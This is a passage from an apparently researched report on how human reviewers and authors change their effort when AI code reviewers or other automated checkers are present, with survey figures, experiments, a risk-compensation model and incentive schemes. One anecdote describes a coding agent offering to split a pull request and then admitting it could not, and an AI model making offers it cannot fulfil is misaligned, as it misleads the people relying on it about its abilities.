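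People commented on human-written changes three percentage points less often when an AI also commented. Mild loafing could explain the gap, but so could a habit of leaving simple changes to the AI. The counts also don't show who commented first.

The gap for agent-written changes is in the opposite direction and much larger. Some of it probably arises because an agent often replies when a person comments on its pull request, and the pull request is then counted as one with an AI comment. People and AI reviewers may also both concentrate on the most important changes. Neither row is good evidence of how carefully anyone read the code.

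### Fewer comments per line

In projects that develop AI, human reviewers now leave far fewer comments per line of changed code than they used to. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, to support their proposal for auditing whether developers understand their own work. They counted human reviewers' comments on particular lines in merged pull requests that a human other than the author had formally reviewed, then divided by the number of lines added or deleted.

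In early 2024, before the coding agents that Bodkin and colleagues could detect had appeared, reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, they wrote about 1.4 per thousand lines on changes with signs of AI use (36% of the earlier rate) and about 1.8 on other changes (46%). These figures exclude accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in a quarter, which are often automated.

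Formal reviews did not decline in the same way. Humans still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors. Reviewers still approved changes but wrote less about each line.

The comparison between AI-assisted and other changes is imprecise because Bodkin and colleagues could identify AI use only from traces such as a tool's signature in the project history. Some tools leave no trace, so the "other" group includes AI-assisted work. More importantly, they did not compare changes that an AI had reviewed with changes that it hadn't. They showed that comments per line fell while AI tools spread, which loafing could explain, but so could several other factors.

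### More code for each reviewer

Reviewers may simply have had more code to get through. The median regular contributor in these projects submitted 2.83 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same total number of comments and spread them over 2.83 times as much code, the rate per line would have fallen to

*1 / 2.83 = 35%*

of its earlier level. The estimate of 2.83 is uncertain, and its plausible range of 2.1 to 3.6 gives rates between 27% and 48%. The observed 36% and 46% both lie within that range. The whole decline could therefore have happened without reviewers writing fewer comments in total.

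This calculation is rough because the growth figure comes from 337 regular contributors, whereas the comment rate covers nearly everyone, and the number of reviewers may have changed. But it shows why comments per line are a poor measure of loafing. A reviewer who works as hard as ever on nearly three times as much code puts less effort into each line because she is overstretched, not because she is loafing. More errors may still escape, particularly if authors have become less careful because they know a review will follow.

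Developers' own accounts fit this explanation. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at the company where they did their interviews. Of those who answered a question about keeping up with reviews, 56% said it had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier. Newman and colleagues also cite a mid-sized company whose management ordered staff to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review rose with output, and AI review largely replaced human review. The pressure to check less came from the volume of work, but it is unclear whether staff would have cut back as much without an AI reviewer to take over.

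### Small comments, silent reading and new projects

An AI that comments first can also leave the human with less to say. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, classified comments from 300 GitHub projects and found that about half of the human comments suggested improvements to clarity, style, structure or maintainability without pointing out a defect. If an AI made all of these suggestions first, people would write about half as many comments even if they searched for defects exactly as before.

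In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Several interviewees said that AI dealt with low-level problems and left them free to think about the rest. But reviewers may also concentrate on design because they no longer have the patience to read every line. One developer who had been asked to stay fully in control of the code told Newman and colleagues about no longer wanting to read it line by line.

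It is harder to rule out that reviewers read the code without commenting. Bodkin and colleagues found human comments on particular lines in only 20% to 26% of pull requests, although humans formally reviewed most of them. At least two thirds of the human reviews must therefore have included no such comment. Some of those reviewers will have read closely and found nothing worth mentioning, while others will have read nothing, and the project history is the same in both cases.

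Counting comments can overstate human effort as well. Of 996 developers who described how they used AI for reviewing, 13% had posted AI-generated comments by hand without changing them. These comments look human-written in the project records, so as this practice spreads, the count of human comments could hold steady while people do less of the thinking.

A changing mix of projects is a less convincing explanation for the fall in comments. The number of active repositories in Bodkin and colleagues' sample grew from 465 to 1,152, and reviewers in the newly active ones might have had more casual habits. But the comment rate fell by a similar amount in the 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study.

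### Longer conversations about AI-written code

Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 conversations from 2022 to November 2025, each attached to a block of changed lines. Conversations started by a human were 11.8% longer on average when an AI agent had written the code, which seems to contradict the decline in commenting.

The difference is only about 0.2 comments per conversation, 1.97 on agent-written code compared with 1.76 on human-written code, and only 6,519 of the conversations involved a human reviewing agent-written code. The 1.97 also includes the agent's own replies. An agent joined in about two thirds of these conversations, so agents wrote at least 0.66 comments per conversation on average, which leaves at most 1.3 for humans. This doesn't show that reviewers wrote less on agent-written code either, because the 1.76 includes replies from the human author.

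Some of the additional exchanges had little to do with checking code. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then explained that it couldn't create pull requests, and the reviewer eventually complained that the agent was making offers it couldn't fulfil.

These results can both be true, because human reviewers could discuss a few blocks of code at length while commenting on a smaller share of the whole. A conversation exists only if somebody comments, so longer conversations don't show how many lines people passed over without commenting.

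The content of the comments is more suggestive of reduced effort. About 31% of the opening comments that humans made on human-written code were questions to clarify what the change did or why, compared with 17% on agent-written code. Reviewers may have put less effort into understanding the agents' work. They may also have expected a poor answer from an agent, or found its description of the change clear enough.

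### An experiment on where reviewers look

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI review affects human reviewers. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, reviewed short programs into which the researchers had planted problems such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and wrong logic. They completed 72 reviews, split equally between three conditions. In the first, the developer had no AI review. In the second, the developer started from a review by GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, the developer started from a supposed AI review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this review and used GPT-4 only to rephrase it.

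| Average per review | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed by the AI | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Listed problems that the developer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the finished review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Problems that the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |

(The fourth row is the third minus the second.)

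Developers who started from GPT-4's review added about three fewer problems of their own. This isn't necessarily loafing, because GPT-4 had already listed some of the problems they would have reported. Their finished reviews were longer, mainly because of minor points. Two independent developers rated the planted problems as more serious, on average, than the other problems GPT-4 raised.

The planted problems are a better test of whether the two checks added up. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of them on average, and developers working alone found about half. If their misses had been unrelated, together they would have found

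*1 − (0.58 × 0.50) = 71%*

The finished reviews contained only 50% of the planted problems. If developers kept all the problems GPT-4 had found, they caught only about one in seven of those it had missed.

This could be because the developers searched less, or because GPT-4 mostly found problems they would have found anyway. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare how often developers with and without GPT-4's review found the same problems that it missed, as the circuit-board researchers did for the defects the robot missed.

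The estimate is also imprecise because there were so few reviews. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, GPT-4's review could plausibly have done anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted problem. If the chance of finding one was 50% without it, the chance with it would be between roughly 33% and 67%. A useful improvement is therefore still possible, although the full 71% lies just outside the range.

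The clearest effect was on where people commented. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, and those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371. Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines in both conditions, but developers with GPT-4's review tended to comment on the same lines as GPT-4. In the chocolate-inspection experiment, red boxes similarly drew people's eyes away from the real fault. If everyone on a team starts from the same AI review, they are more likely to miss the same errors, and an additional reviewer adds less.

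Even with the complete review, the developers took as long as people without AI, because they had to understand each AI comment and check it against the code. They were no more confident in their reviews either. On these measures, they spent their time differently but did not work less, which looks more like automation bias than social loafing.

The programs were at most 528 lines long, and the developers had no colleagues waiting for the code and no responsibility for what happened to it afterwards. A busy reviewer at work has more reason to review less carefully, but also more to lose if they miss a serious fault. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models available in 2026, which reviewers may have more reason to trust.

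Evidence from companies so far provides little information about human effort. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average. The delay could come from people dealing with the comments or from pull requests waiting in a queue.

Developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, tried one tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that they could consult on demand. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that they generally preferred the AI to go first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues found that when the AI went first, developers focused on the lines it had flagged.

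### How good the AI's check is

Whether to rely on an AI reviewer depends on how many errors it misses. Projects usually don't know this, so researchers often measure how many of its suggestions pull request authors adopt instead. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if the author changed the line to be closer to the suggested code and the change was still in the merged version.

| | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
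|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with replacement code | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Approximate number adopted | 14,600 | 14,500 |
| Suggestions about defects | 33,019 | 616 |
| Adopted | 16.7% | 53.7% |
| Approximate number adopted | 5,500 | 330 |

Pull request authors adopted a much smaller share of the AI's suggestions than of the human reviewers', but about the same number overall. They also adopted far more suggestions about defects from the AI than from humans. This comparison is unfair to the human reviewers, who may describe a defect in words and leave the author to fix it, but it shows that a second check can be useful even when authors adopt only a small share of its suggestions.

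Adoption is an imperfect measure of whether a suggestion was right. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations started by an AI received no reply. In these cases, the pull request's author may have ignored a correct warning, fixed the problem in a different way or seen at once that the AI was mistaken. Some adopted suggestions may also have made the code worse. On average, adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did.

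The adoption rate also doesn't measure how many errors the AI missed. An AI could be right in every comment and still miss most of the defects, or raise many false alarms and miss almost none. A reviewer who sees authors reject five out of six suggestions has good reason to doubt the AI's next comment, but she learns much less about the lines it didn't comment on, where her own search matters most.

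Under the collective effort model, people should loaf less beside a partner who seems unreliable. Reviewers who judge an AI by its rejected suggestions may therefore keep searching even when it misses very little, while those who judge it by the number of real defects it finds may relax even though it still misses some. The project records can't show how reviewers judge the AI.

### What reviewers report

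In the survey of developers by Newman and colleagues, 89% of 1,202 respondents said they had checked whether AI comments on pull requests were valid or relevant, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI.

These answers are compatible, because checking the AI's comments only catches the wrong ones. A reviewer can investigate every problem the AI reports and never look for problems it missed. The developers in Tufano's experiment did something similar when they spent their time on GPT-4's comments and commented on fewer lines.

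A majority of respondents (54%) said that at least half the time, the AI's comments did not cover all the important issues. For these respondents, a light review is hard to justify as rational reliance on the AI unless missed issues are easy to fix later or the reviewer has no time to look for them. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 42% of respondents felt more pressure to review quickly and 13% felt less.

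Even so, 78% of respondents thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse. The majority may be right, since an AI can catch more errors than people miss by reviewing less thoroughly. But the survey did not measure errors, and only about 9% of those invited took part. Developers with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer.

Some comments from the interviews concern responsibility more than effort. One developer avoided running an AI review on a colleague's code because whoever ran it would have to verify all of its comments. Another had seen authors who noticed AI comments on a change assume that no human had reviewed it. It can therefore become unclear who is responsible for the second check, even if no one has decided to do less.

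### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A field experiment could isolate the effect on the human reviewer if every pull request went through the same AI review first. The author would deal with the AI's comments before a colleague saw the code. The researchers would then randomly assign each pull request to one of three conditions:

- The reviewer sees the AI's comments.
- The reviewer knows that an AI has checked the code but can't see its comments.
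- The reviewer believes that no AI has checked the code.

The last condition requires some concealment, so developers would have to agree in advance that the information they received might be incomplete.

Authors would already have fixed the small problems in every condition, so a drop in human comments in one condition could not be due simply to the AI leaving less to comment on. Random assignment would also balance the size of the changes, the projects and the share of AI-written code. If reviewers searched less when they knew about the AI's check but couldn't see its comments, the cause would be knowing that another checker had been there. If they searched less only when they could see the comments, the comments probably directed their attention.

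The review tool would record which changed lines each reviewer displayed, for how long, and whether the reviewer ran the code. The circuit-board experiment showed that people can look over the whole area and still miss defects, so the researchers would also need to plant defects in lines without AI comments and remove them before anyone merged the code. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of planted defects found, they would need about 390 planted defects in each condition, and more if each reviewer handled several. Tufano's experiment was much too small to detect a drop of that size.

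The researchers could separate loafing from reliance on a good checker by assessing only some reviewers individually, as in the proposed new version of the circuit-board experiment. They would tell half the reviewers that a senior colleague would assess what they had found themselves, and the other half that only the quality of the merged code would count. Loafing would reduce effort mainly in the second group.

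A reviewer may also use the time saved on an AI-checked pull request to search the next one more carefully, which would exaggerate the difference between the two reviews. To measure the effect on a whole team, researchers would have to introduce the AI reviewer to teams in random order over several months and compare each team's total reviewing time and the defects that users later reported. They would also have to record how much code each team produced, because a company that expects AI to speed up reviewing may ask its developers for more code.

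## Authors who expect a checker to catch their mistakes

The people who produce the work can also put in less effort. A programmer who expects a reviewer to catch her bugs may take less care to avoid them, an effect called risk compensation. If authors become careless enough, more errors get through with a checker than without one. In the Berlin experiments, people who checked first did not reduce their effort when someone else would check after them, but they were looking for other people's mistakes rather than trying to avoid their own.

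### Drivers in safer cars

The best-known research on risk compensation is about cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the effects of these rules in 1975 and found that deaths had not fallen at all, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes him as saying that this was the finding he could present most confidently.

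Peltzman's explanation was that drivers have a "demand for risk". Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarised the argument as saying that the rules protected people inside cars, but more people outside them died. Robertson pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants.

Most later estimates of the offset were smaller. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that the rules had reduced deaths, with little or no sign of riskier driving. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but also found that the equipment's protection far outweighed it. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) concluded that changes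 in driving made the rules considerably less effective, though it could not estimate the effect precisely.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports a full offset in Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973. Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and on average the safety changes left the number of driver casualties the same. Racing drivers gain far more from speed than commuters do, so they have more reason to use extra safety to go faster.

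*An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) reports that most tests on ordinary roads have found at least some offset. But those tests used aggregate figures, such as national totals, which can't show whether the people in the safer cars were the ones who drove less carefully. The research is a good reason to look for risk compensation among authors, but not to assume that it cancels the benefit of a checker.

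### How a checker can let more errors through

A simple model shows when an author's reduced effort would outweigh the checker's help. Its numbers are invented, so it doesn't estimate how real authors behave.

Suppose an author finds a share *e* of her own errors before she hands over her work. Each further error is harder to find than the last, so her effort costs *k·e²/2* for every error she originally made. A checker then catches a share *d* of the errors she left, and she pays *L* for each one that escapes. Her expected cost per original error is

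*k·e²/2 + (1 − e)(1 − d)·L*

A little more care costs her *k·e* per unit and saves her *(1 − d)·L*. She does best when these are equal, which gives

*e = (1 − d)·L/k*

The better the checker, the less the author gains from finding an error herself. The table shows the result when *L/k* is 0.9, which means she would find 90% of her errors if nobody checked her work.

| Checker catches | Author catches | Errors that escape | Errors that would escape if the author still caught 90% |
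|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 67.5% | 24.4% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 45% | 27.5% | 5% |
| 75% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

A checker that catches half the errors nearly triples the number that escape. The author used to leave 10% of her errors in the work and now leaves 55%, so the checker receives more than five times as many and removes half of them. A checker that catches 90% receives about nine times as many errors as the author used to leave, but removes nearly all of them. With these numbers, a checker must catch more than 89% of errors for fewer to escape than with no checker.

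The risk that a checker will increase the number of errors that escape is greatest with careful authors. If an author would find only half of her errors by herself (*L/k* = 0.5), no checker in this model can increase that number, because she was taking little care to begin with and can't reduce it much.

With the 50% checker, more errors escape, but the author's combined effort and losses fall by about 30%. That is a sensible trade if nobody else suffers from her errors, but readers, customers or patients often bear some of the harm. Leaving aside the cost of the checker, it does more harm than good only if the total harm from an escaped error, including the author's share, is at least 1.9 times the author's share.

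The gradual decline in care comes from assuming that each further error is harder to find than the last. Suppose instead that every error takes the same effort to find, that the author can find at most 90% of them, and that the effort of finding one is 40% as bad for her as letting it escape. She then finds as many as she can if the checker misses more than 40% of errors, and looks for none if it misses fewer. Only 5% of errors would escape with a checker that catches 50%, but 35% would escape with one that catches 65%, because she would stop looking. Aouad and colleagues derive a similar sudden drop in one version of their model of people working with AI.

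Both versions also treat all errors alike. A spelling checker is good at finding mistyped words but poor at finding correctly spelled words in the wrong place. A writer who knows this can leave the typos to the software and concentrate on the other errors, which might reduce the number of both kinds that go uncorrected.

### Errors that the checker finds

So far, the author has paid nothing for an error that the checker catches. In many jobs she does pay something, because she has to redo the work or a colleague thinks less of her. If each error that the checker finds costs her *F*, she chooses

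*e = [(1 − d)·L + d·F]/k*

If *F* equals *L*, an error is equally bad for her whether or not the checker finds it. She keeps catching 90% of errors, and a checker that catches half of the rest cuts escaped errors from 10% to 5%. If *F* is half of *L*, she catches only 67.5%, and about 16% escape, more than the 10% that escape without a checker. When *F* is about 78% of *L*, the same share of errors escapes with this checker as without it.

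The model therefore predicts that authors will reduce their effort more before a private check by software than before a review by a colleague. Bugs have very little consequence for a programmer when an AI tool lists them within seconds and nobody else can see them, whereas bugs found by a colleague delay her work and may embarrass her.

### Less care beforehand, or trust afterwards

Authors can also let errors through because they trust the checker's results. A writer who sees no red underlining may decide that her letter is finished, even if she wrote it as carefully as ever. This is automation bias, whereas risk compensation means taking less care before the checker responds. Telling them apart requires a record of the work from before the checker responded.

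Experiments on spelling and grammar checkers usually don't test authors on their own writing. Dennis Galletta of the University of Pittsburgh, for example, had students correct a business letter in Microsoft Word with the checker on or off. The Daily Northwestern's *Pitt study fails MS Word grammar spell checker* (2003) gives early figures for 33 undergraduates. Students with high verbal test scores made an average of 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while lower scorers made 12.3 without it and 17 with it. These averages are very uncertain because the 33 students were divided among four groups.

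In the full experiment, 65 students corrected a letter. The software correctly flagged five errors, missed another five and wrongly flagged five correct phrases. Students with the software on fixed more of the errors it flagged, but also wrongly changed more of the correct phrases. Among students with high verbal scores, those using the software left in nearly twice as many of the errors it missed as those working without it.

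Like the careful author in the model, the stronger students had the most to lose from having a checker. But the students had not written the letter, and they could see the software's marks from the start. They were like the inspector who follows a robot, so the experiment is evidence that people trust a checker's verdict, not that they write less carefully when they expect one.

Typing on a phone comes closer to the author's position, because autocorrect fixes mistakes after the typist makes them. Nikola Banovic and his colleagues found that expert typists slow down when mistakes have serious consequences, according to Make4all's *Text entry*. Typists also remained wary of mistakes when autocorrect was on, and in the researchers' model this caution limits how much speed a very accurate autocorrect can add. They may have become somewhat less careful, but not as much as the software would have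 allowed.

### Prescribing with alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) recorded mistakes of both kinds. In the experiment, 120 medical students prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient, which the students were supposed to leave out. For some patients, the prescribing system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For others, it correctly warned them as soon as they entered the dangerous medicine. For the rest, it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine but warned them about a safe one.

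| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine missed | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Safe comparison medicine left out | 7% | 5% | 64% |
| Students' own errors (total) | 137 | 86 | 91 |
| Wrong doses among these | 43 | 29 | 22 |

The second row clearly shows trust in the verdict, since students dropped a safe medicine after the system warned them about it. The first row is harder to interpret. Students who missed the dangerous medicine may have entered it without looking it up because they expected an alert, which would be risk compensation. Or they may have had doubts but dismissed them when no alert appeared. Logs showing whether students opened the drug reference before or after entering each medicine could help distinguish these explanations.

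The students' own errors are the best evidence of how careful they were before the system checked their work. Most were copying mistakes unrelated to the dangers the researchers had planted. The researchers had not told students which kinds of error the system would look for, so the students could reasonably have expected it to catch a wrong dose. If that expectation had made them careless, they should have made more of these errors when alerts were on, but they made about a third fewer.

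Lyell and colleagues did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. Something other than care may also explain it, such as students having more to look up when they knew there would be no alerts. But there is no sign of risk compensation in the figures for copying prescriptions, even though the same students relied heavily on the alerts to spot dangerous medicines.

A reading experiment gave the opposite result. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) describes a study in which students read a text and answered 12 questions about it. The experimenters randomly chose who would get feedback and a chance to correct their answers. Students who knew they would get that chance read faster than those who did not. Faster reading suggests less care, but feedback made their answers more accurate, so the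 second chance more than made up for whatever they missed.

### Students who let the grader find their bugs

Many programming courses use an autograder, a program that runs tests on students' code and reports a score. At the University of California, Berkeley, students can run such tests on their own computers. *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020) reports that students often run them after every change to their code, and warns that they may come to depend on this.

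In *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity*, Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues changed how bugs were penalized in a third-year software engineering course in Vancouver. In the autumn of 2019, 163 pairs of students could submit code repeatedly and keep their best score, so a bug that the grader found carried no penalty. They used the grader in place of their own tests. In the following term, 137 pairs received a permanent penalty equal to half of any drop in their score from one submission to the next, except for their worst drop, which the teachers forgave.

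| | Best score counts | Penalty for drops |
|---|---|---|
| Average submissions per pair | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Median mark | 97% | 96% |
| Average mark | 92% | 82% |

Of the 241 students who answered a survey, 83 said they had tested their own code more because of the penalty, and 163 said they had been more cautious. One wrote that in earlier courses they had tested their changes with the autograder instead of writing their own tests. Relying on the autograder in this way means taking less care beforehand, and it is the clearest sign of risk compensation in any of these studies. The students' response to the penalty also matches what the model predicts when authors are penalized for errors that the checker finds.

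However, the teachers also changed other rules between the two terms. They stopped giving marks for how much of the code the students' own tests covered, and they removed a 12-hour wait between grades. The first term's count also includes submissions that students made only to share unfinished code with their partner. Some of the drop from nearly nine submissions to fewer than five may therefore not be due to students taking more care.

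The fall in the average mark suggests that some authors avoid the checker, a response the model leaves out. Twelve groups reported that they stopped at 90% to 95% because another submission might lower their score, and one group waited so long that it missed the deadline. Penalizing authors for errors gives them a reason to be careful, but it also discourages them from submitting work they could still improve.

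Frequent use of an auto-grader isn't necessarily a bad sign. *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025) found that students at five American community colleges who looked at the grader's feedback more often tended to score higher. More diligent students may look more often, so this doesn't show how carefully anyone wrote their code before seeing the feedback.

### Programmers with scanners and AI reviewers

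Professional programmers have similar safeguards, including automated tests and scanners that search code for security flaws. No experiment seems to have measured whether programmers write less carefully because these tools will run afterwards. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites earlier research which found that some developers avoid security scanners because the warnings lack the context needed to act on them. Scanners are unlikely to make these developers less careful.

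*From Preventive to Reactive* compares professional developers who learned their trade before AI coding tools, adopted them in mid-career or have always used them. It reports that developers appear to have shifted from thinking about security while writing code to thinking about it during later review. That resembles risk compensation, but AI helped these developers write the code. They may have thought about security later because they first read the code closely during review, not because they expected someone else to catch the flaws.

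The nearest field evidence on authors who face an AI reviewer comes from Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* They studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, an AI tool that comments on pull requests, in 3,937 projects written mainly in Python. They compared 689 maintainers, who decide whether to accept changes, before and after the tool first appeared in their reviews. To account for general trends, they used maintainers who had not yet started using the tool as a comparison group.

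After the tool arrived, maintainers handled about 8% more pull requests from human accounts. Most of the increase came in the first month, and the number later fell below that of the comparison group. These pull requests also became smaller, adding about 14% fewer lines and changing 34% fewer files. Review comments per pull request rose by about 14% across all pull requests.

The early rush and the additional comments would make sense if authors submitted rougher work and let the AI find the problems. But the AI may have written many of those comments. Changes may have become smaller because authors were more cautious, or because they split their work into pieces that an AI could review more easily. Xu and colleagues did not count the bugs in the code as first submitted, so they can't tell whether authors took less care. Maintainers also chose when to use the tool, perhaps at times when their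 projects were changing in other ways.

### Writing for an AI reviewer

No published experiment appears to measure how carefully people write code or text when they know an AI will review it. Studies of AI feedback often begin after the first draft. In a German experiment described by The Hechinger Report, 200 secondary school students received AI feedback on an essay they had already drafted. Their revised essays were better than those of 250 students who revised without it. This shows that the feedback helped, but the experiment did not measure how expecting feedback would have affected the first draft.

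*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) asked 51 peer reviewers whether using the AI made them feel less accountable for their reviews. On average they disagreed slightly, but not by enough to rule out a neutral average. Feeling accountable is also different from being careful, as the circuit-board experiment showed.

People can act differently when they expect an AI to assess their work. University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* describes twelve studies with 13,342 participants, in which people tried to seem more analytical in job applications when they believed that an AI would assess them. The studies did not measure how many mistakes they made.

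A direct test would give programmers the same task and randomly vary what review they are told to expect. One group would expect no review, a second would expect review by an AI that catches about half of all bugs, a third by an AI that catches about 90%, and a fourth by a colleague who catches about half. Everyone would lose some pay for each bug in the final program, and half the programmers in each reviewed group would also lose pay for each bug the reviewer finds.

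The programmers would hand in a first version before any review, and the researchers would run hidden tests to count its bugs. They would also record how long each person spent rereading the code and how many tests each person ran. If people compensate for risk, their first versions should have more bugs when they expect a review, especially by the 90% AI. The model predicts a smaller increase, or none, among people who pay for the bugs that the reviewer finds. The researchers would need about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from an average of four bugs per program to five, assuming a standard deviation of three.

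A second stage could measure how much the programmers trust the AI's review. Everyone who expected an AI review would get time to revise their code, but a randomly chosen half would see the AI's comments before revising and the rest only afterwards. If those who saw the comments first fixed fewer of the bugs the AI had missed, they would be relying on its review. The programmers would also need to repeat both stages over several weeks, because they may start out careful and relax only after seeing what the AI catches.

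## Ways to keep the second check careful

People check less for several reasons, and removing one can leave the others in place. For example, a bonus won't help a reviewer who doesn't understand the code, and neither a bonus nor understanding will help if her eyes go straight to the AI's marks.

### Paying for independent work

Someone who can accept an AI's answer without effort needs a reason to work out her own. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, calculated when this is worthwhile for a person who earns *γ* for a correct answer, loses *β* for a wrong one, and finds the effort as bad as losing *λ*. If the AI is right with probability *P*(AI) and she would be right with probability *P*(H), she does best to accept its answer when

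*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*)

Suppose a correct answer earns her 6 pence, a wrong one costs her nothing, and she dislikes the effort as much as losing 1 penny. She should accept the AI's answer even if her own would be up to 17 percentage points more likely to be right. Relying on the AI is rational for her, but bad for an employer who loses far more than 6 pence from each mistake. A bonus of *λ* / *P*(H) for each correct answer she works out herself, which is 2 pence if she is right half the time, would exactly offset the effort.

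Holstein and colleagues tested two such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. They could accept that answer or move to another screen and choose one of 16 categories themselves. People earned a bonus for working independently, even when they reached the same answer as the AI.

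| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus if the person chose it independently | – | 3p | 6p |
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to answer, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

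Both bonuses clearly made people accept fewer AI answers outright, but it is much less certain that they changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant (t = 5.04), but also give its size as 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would give a t of only about 0.5. The same problem affects their most encouraging result, a gain of about 7 points on images where people tended to do better than the AI.

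The bonus on every image also encouraged gaming. Some participants said they chose to answer for themselves only to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. The share who did this is lower than the 45% in the table, which also includes people who honestly reached the same answer as the AI. With the targeted bonus, people found the task more demanding and completed fewer images, so they gave roughly 15 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16 without a bonus.

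An employer who wants to use the targeted bonus must know the correct answer, whether the person worked independently, and how likely the AI is to be right on each task. The software in this experiment recorded only that people had pressed the button to answer for themselves, so they could game the bonus.

### Paying people to find planted errors

The payment scheme that Yin and colleagues propose as an answer to the contracting paradox doesn't require the employer to observe independent work. It has four steps:

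1. On a small, random share of tasks, the employer replaces the AI's output with a wrong one. The employer already knows the right answer to these tasks.
2. The worker knows how often this happens and what the bonus is, but not which tasks contain a planted error.
3. She checks the outputs and submits her answers.
4. The employer pays her a bonus for each planted error she has corrected.

Because any task could contain a planted error, she has a reason to check them all. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a check costs her $1 in effort and finds 80% of errors. If the employer plants errors in a share *ρ* of tasks, the bonus that makes checking worthwhile is

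*$1 / (ρ × 0.8)*

If one task in 20 contains errors, the bonus is $25 for each error she corrects, or an average of $1 per task. The formula doesn't include the AI's own error rate, so the bonus stays the same as the AI improves.

In the earlier example, checking an AI that was wrong 0.1% of the time cost so much that the firm was better off skipping the check and losing $10 per item. If each planted error costs $20 to prepare, the new scheme would cost about $4 per item, including losses from errors that still escape, so checking would be worthwhile again.

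The employer can plant errors by altering the AI's output or by reusing errors that people have already corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in large numbers, but workers may notice that they look different from the AI's usual mistakes. Past errors are realistic, but a very reliable AI makes few of them.

The scheme also has a loophole when a task has only two possible answers. A worker could reverse every AI answer without checking it and collect every bonus. Yin and colleagues' model excludes this by assuming that a worker who finds no error submits the AI's answer. In practice, an employer would need to penalise people for changing correct answers.

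No published test has tried the scheme with real reviewers. Yin and colleagues applied it to existing data from an election survey and a study of proteins, and assumed that workers would respond as the model predicts. Under that assumption, the scheme and a better choice of which items to send to people together cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the protein study.

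### Planted errors in baggage screening

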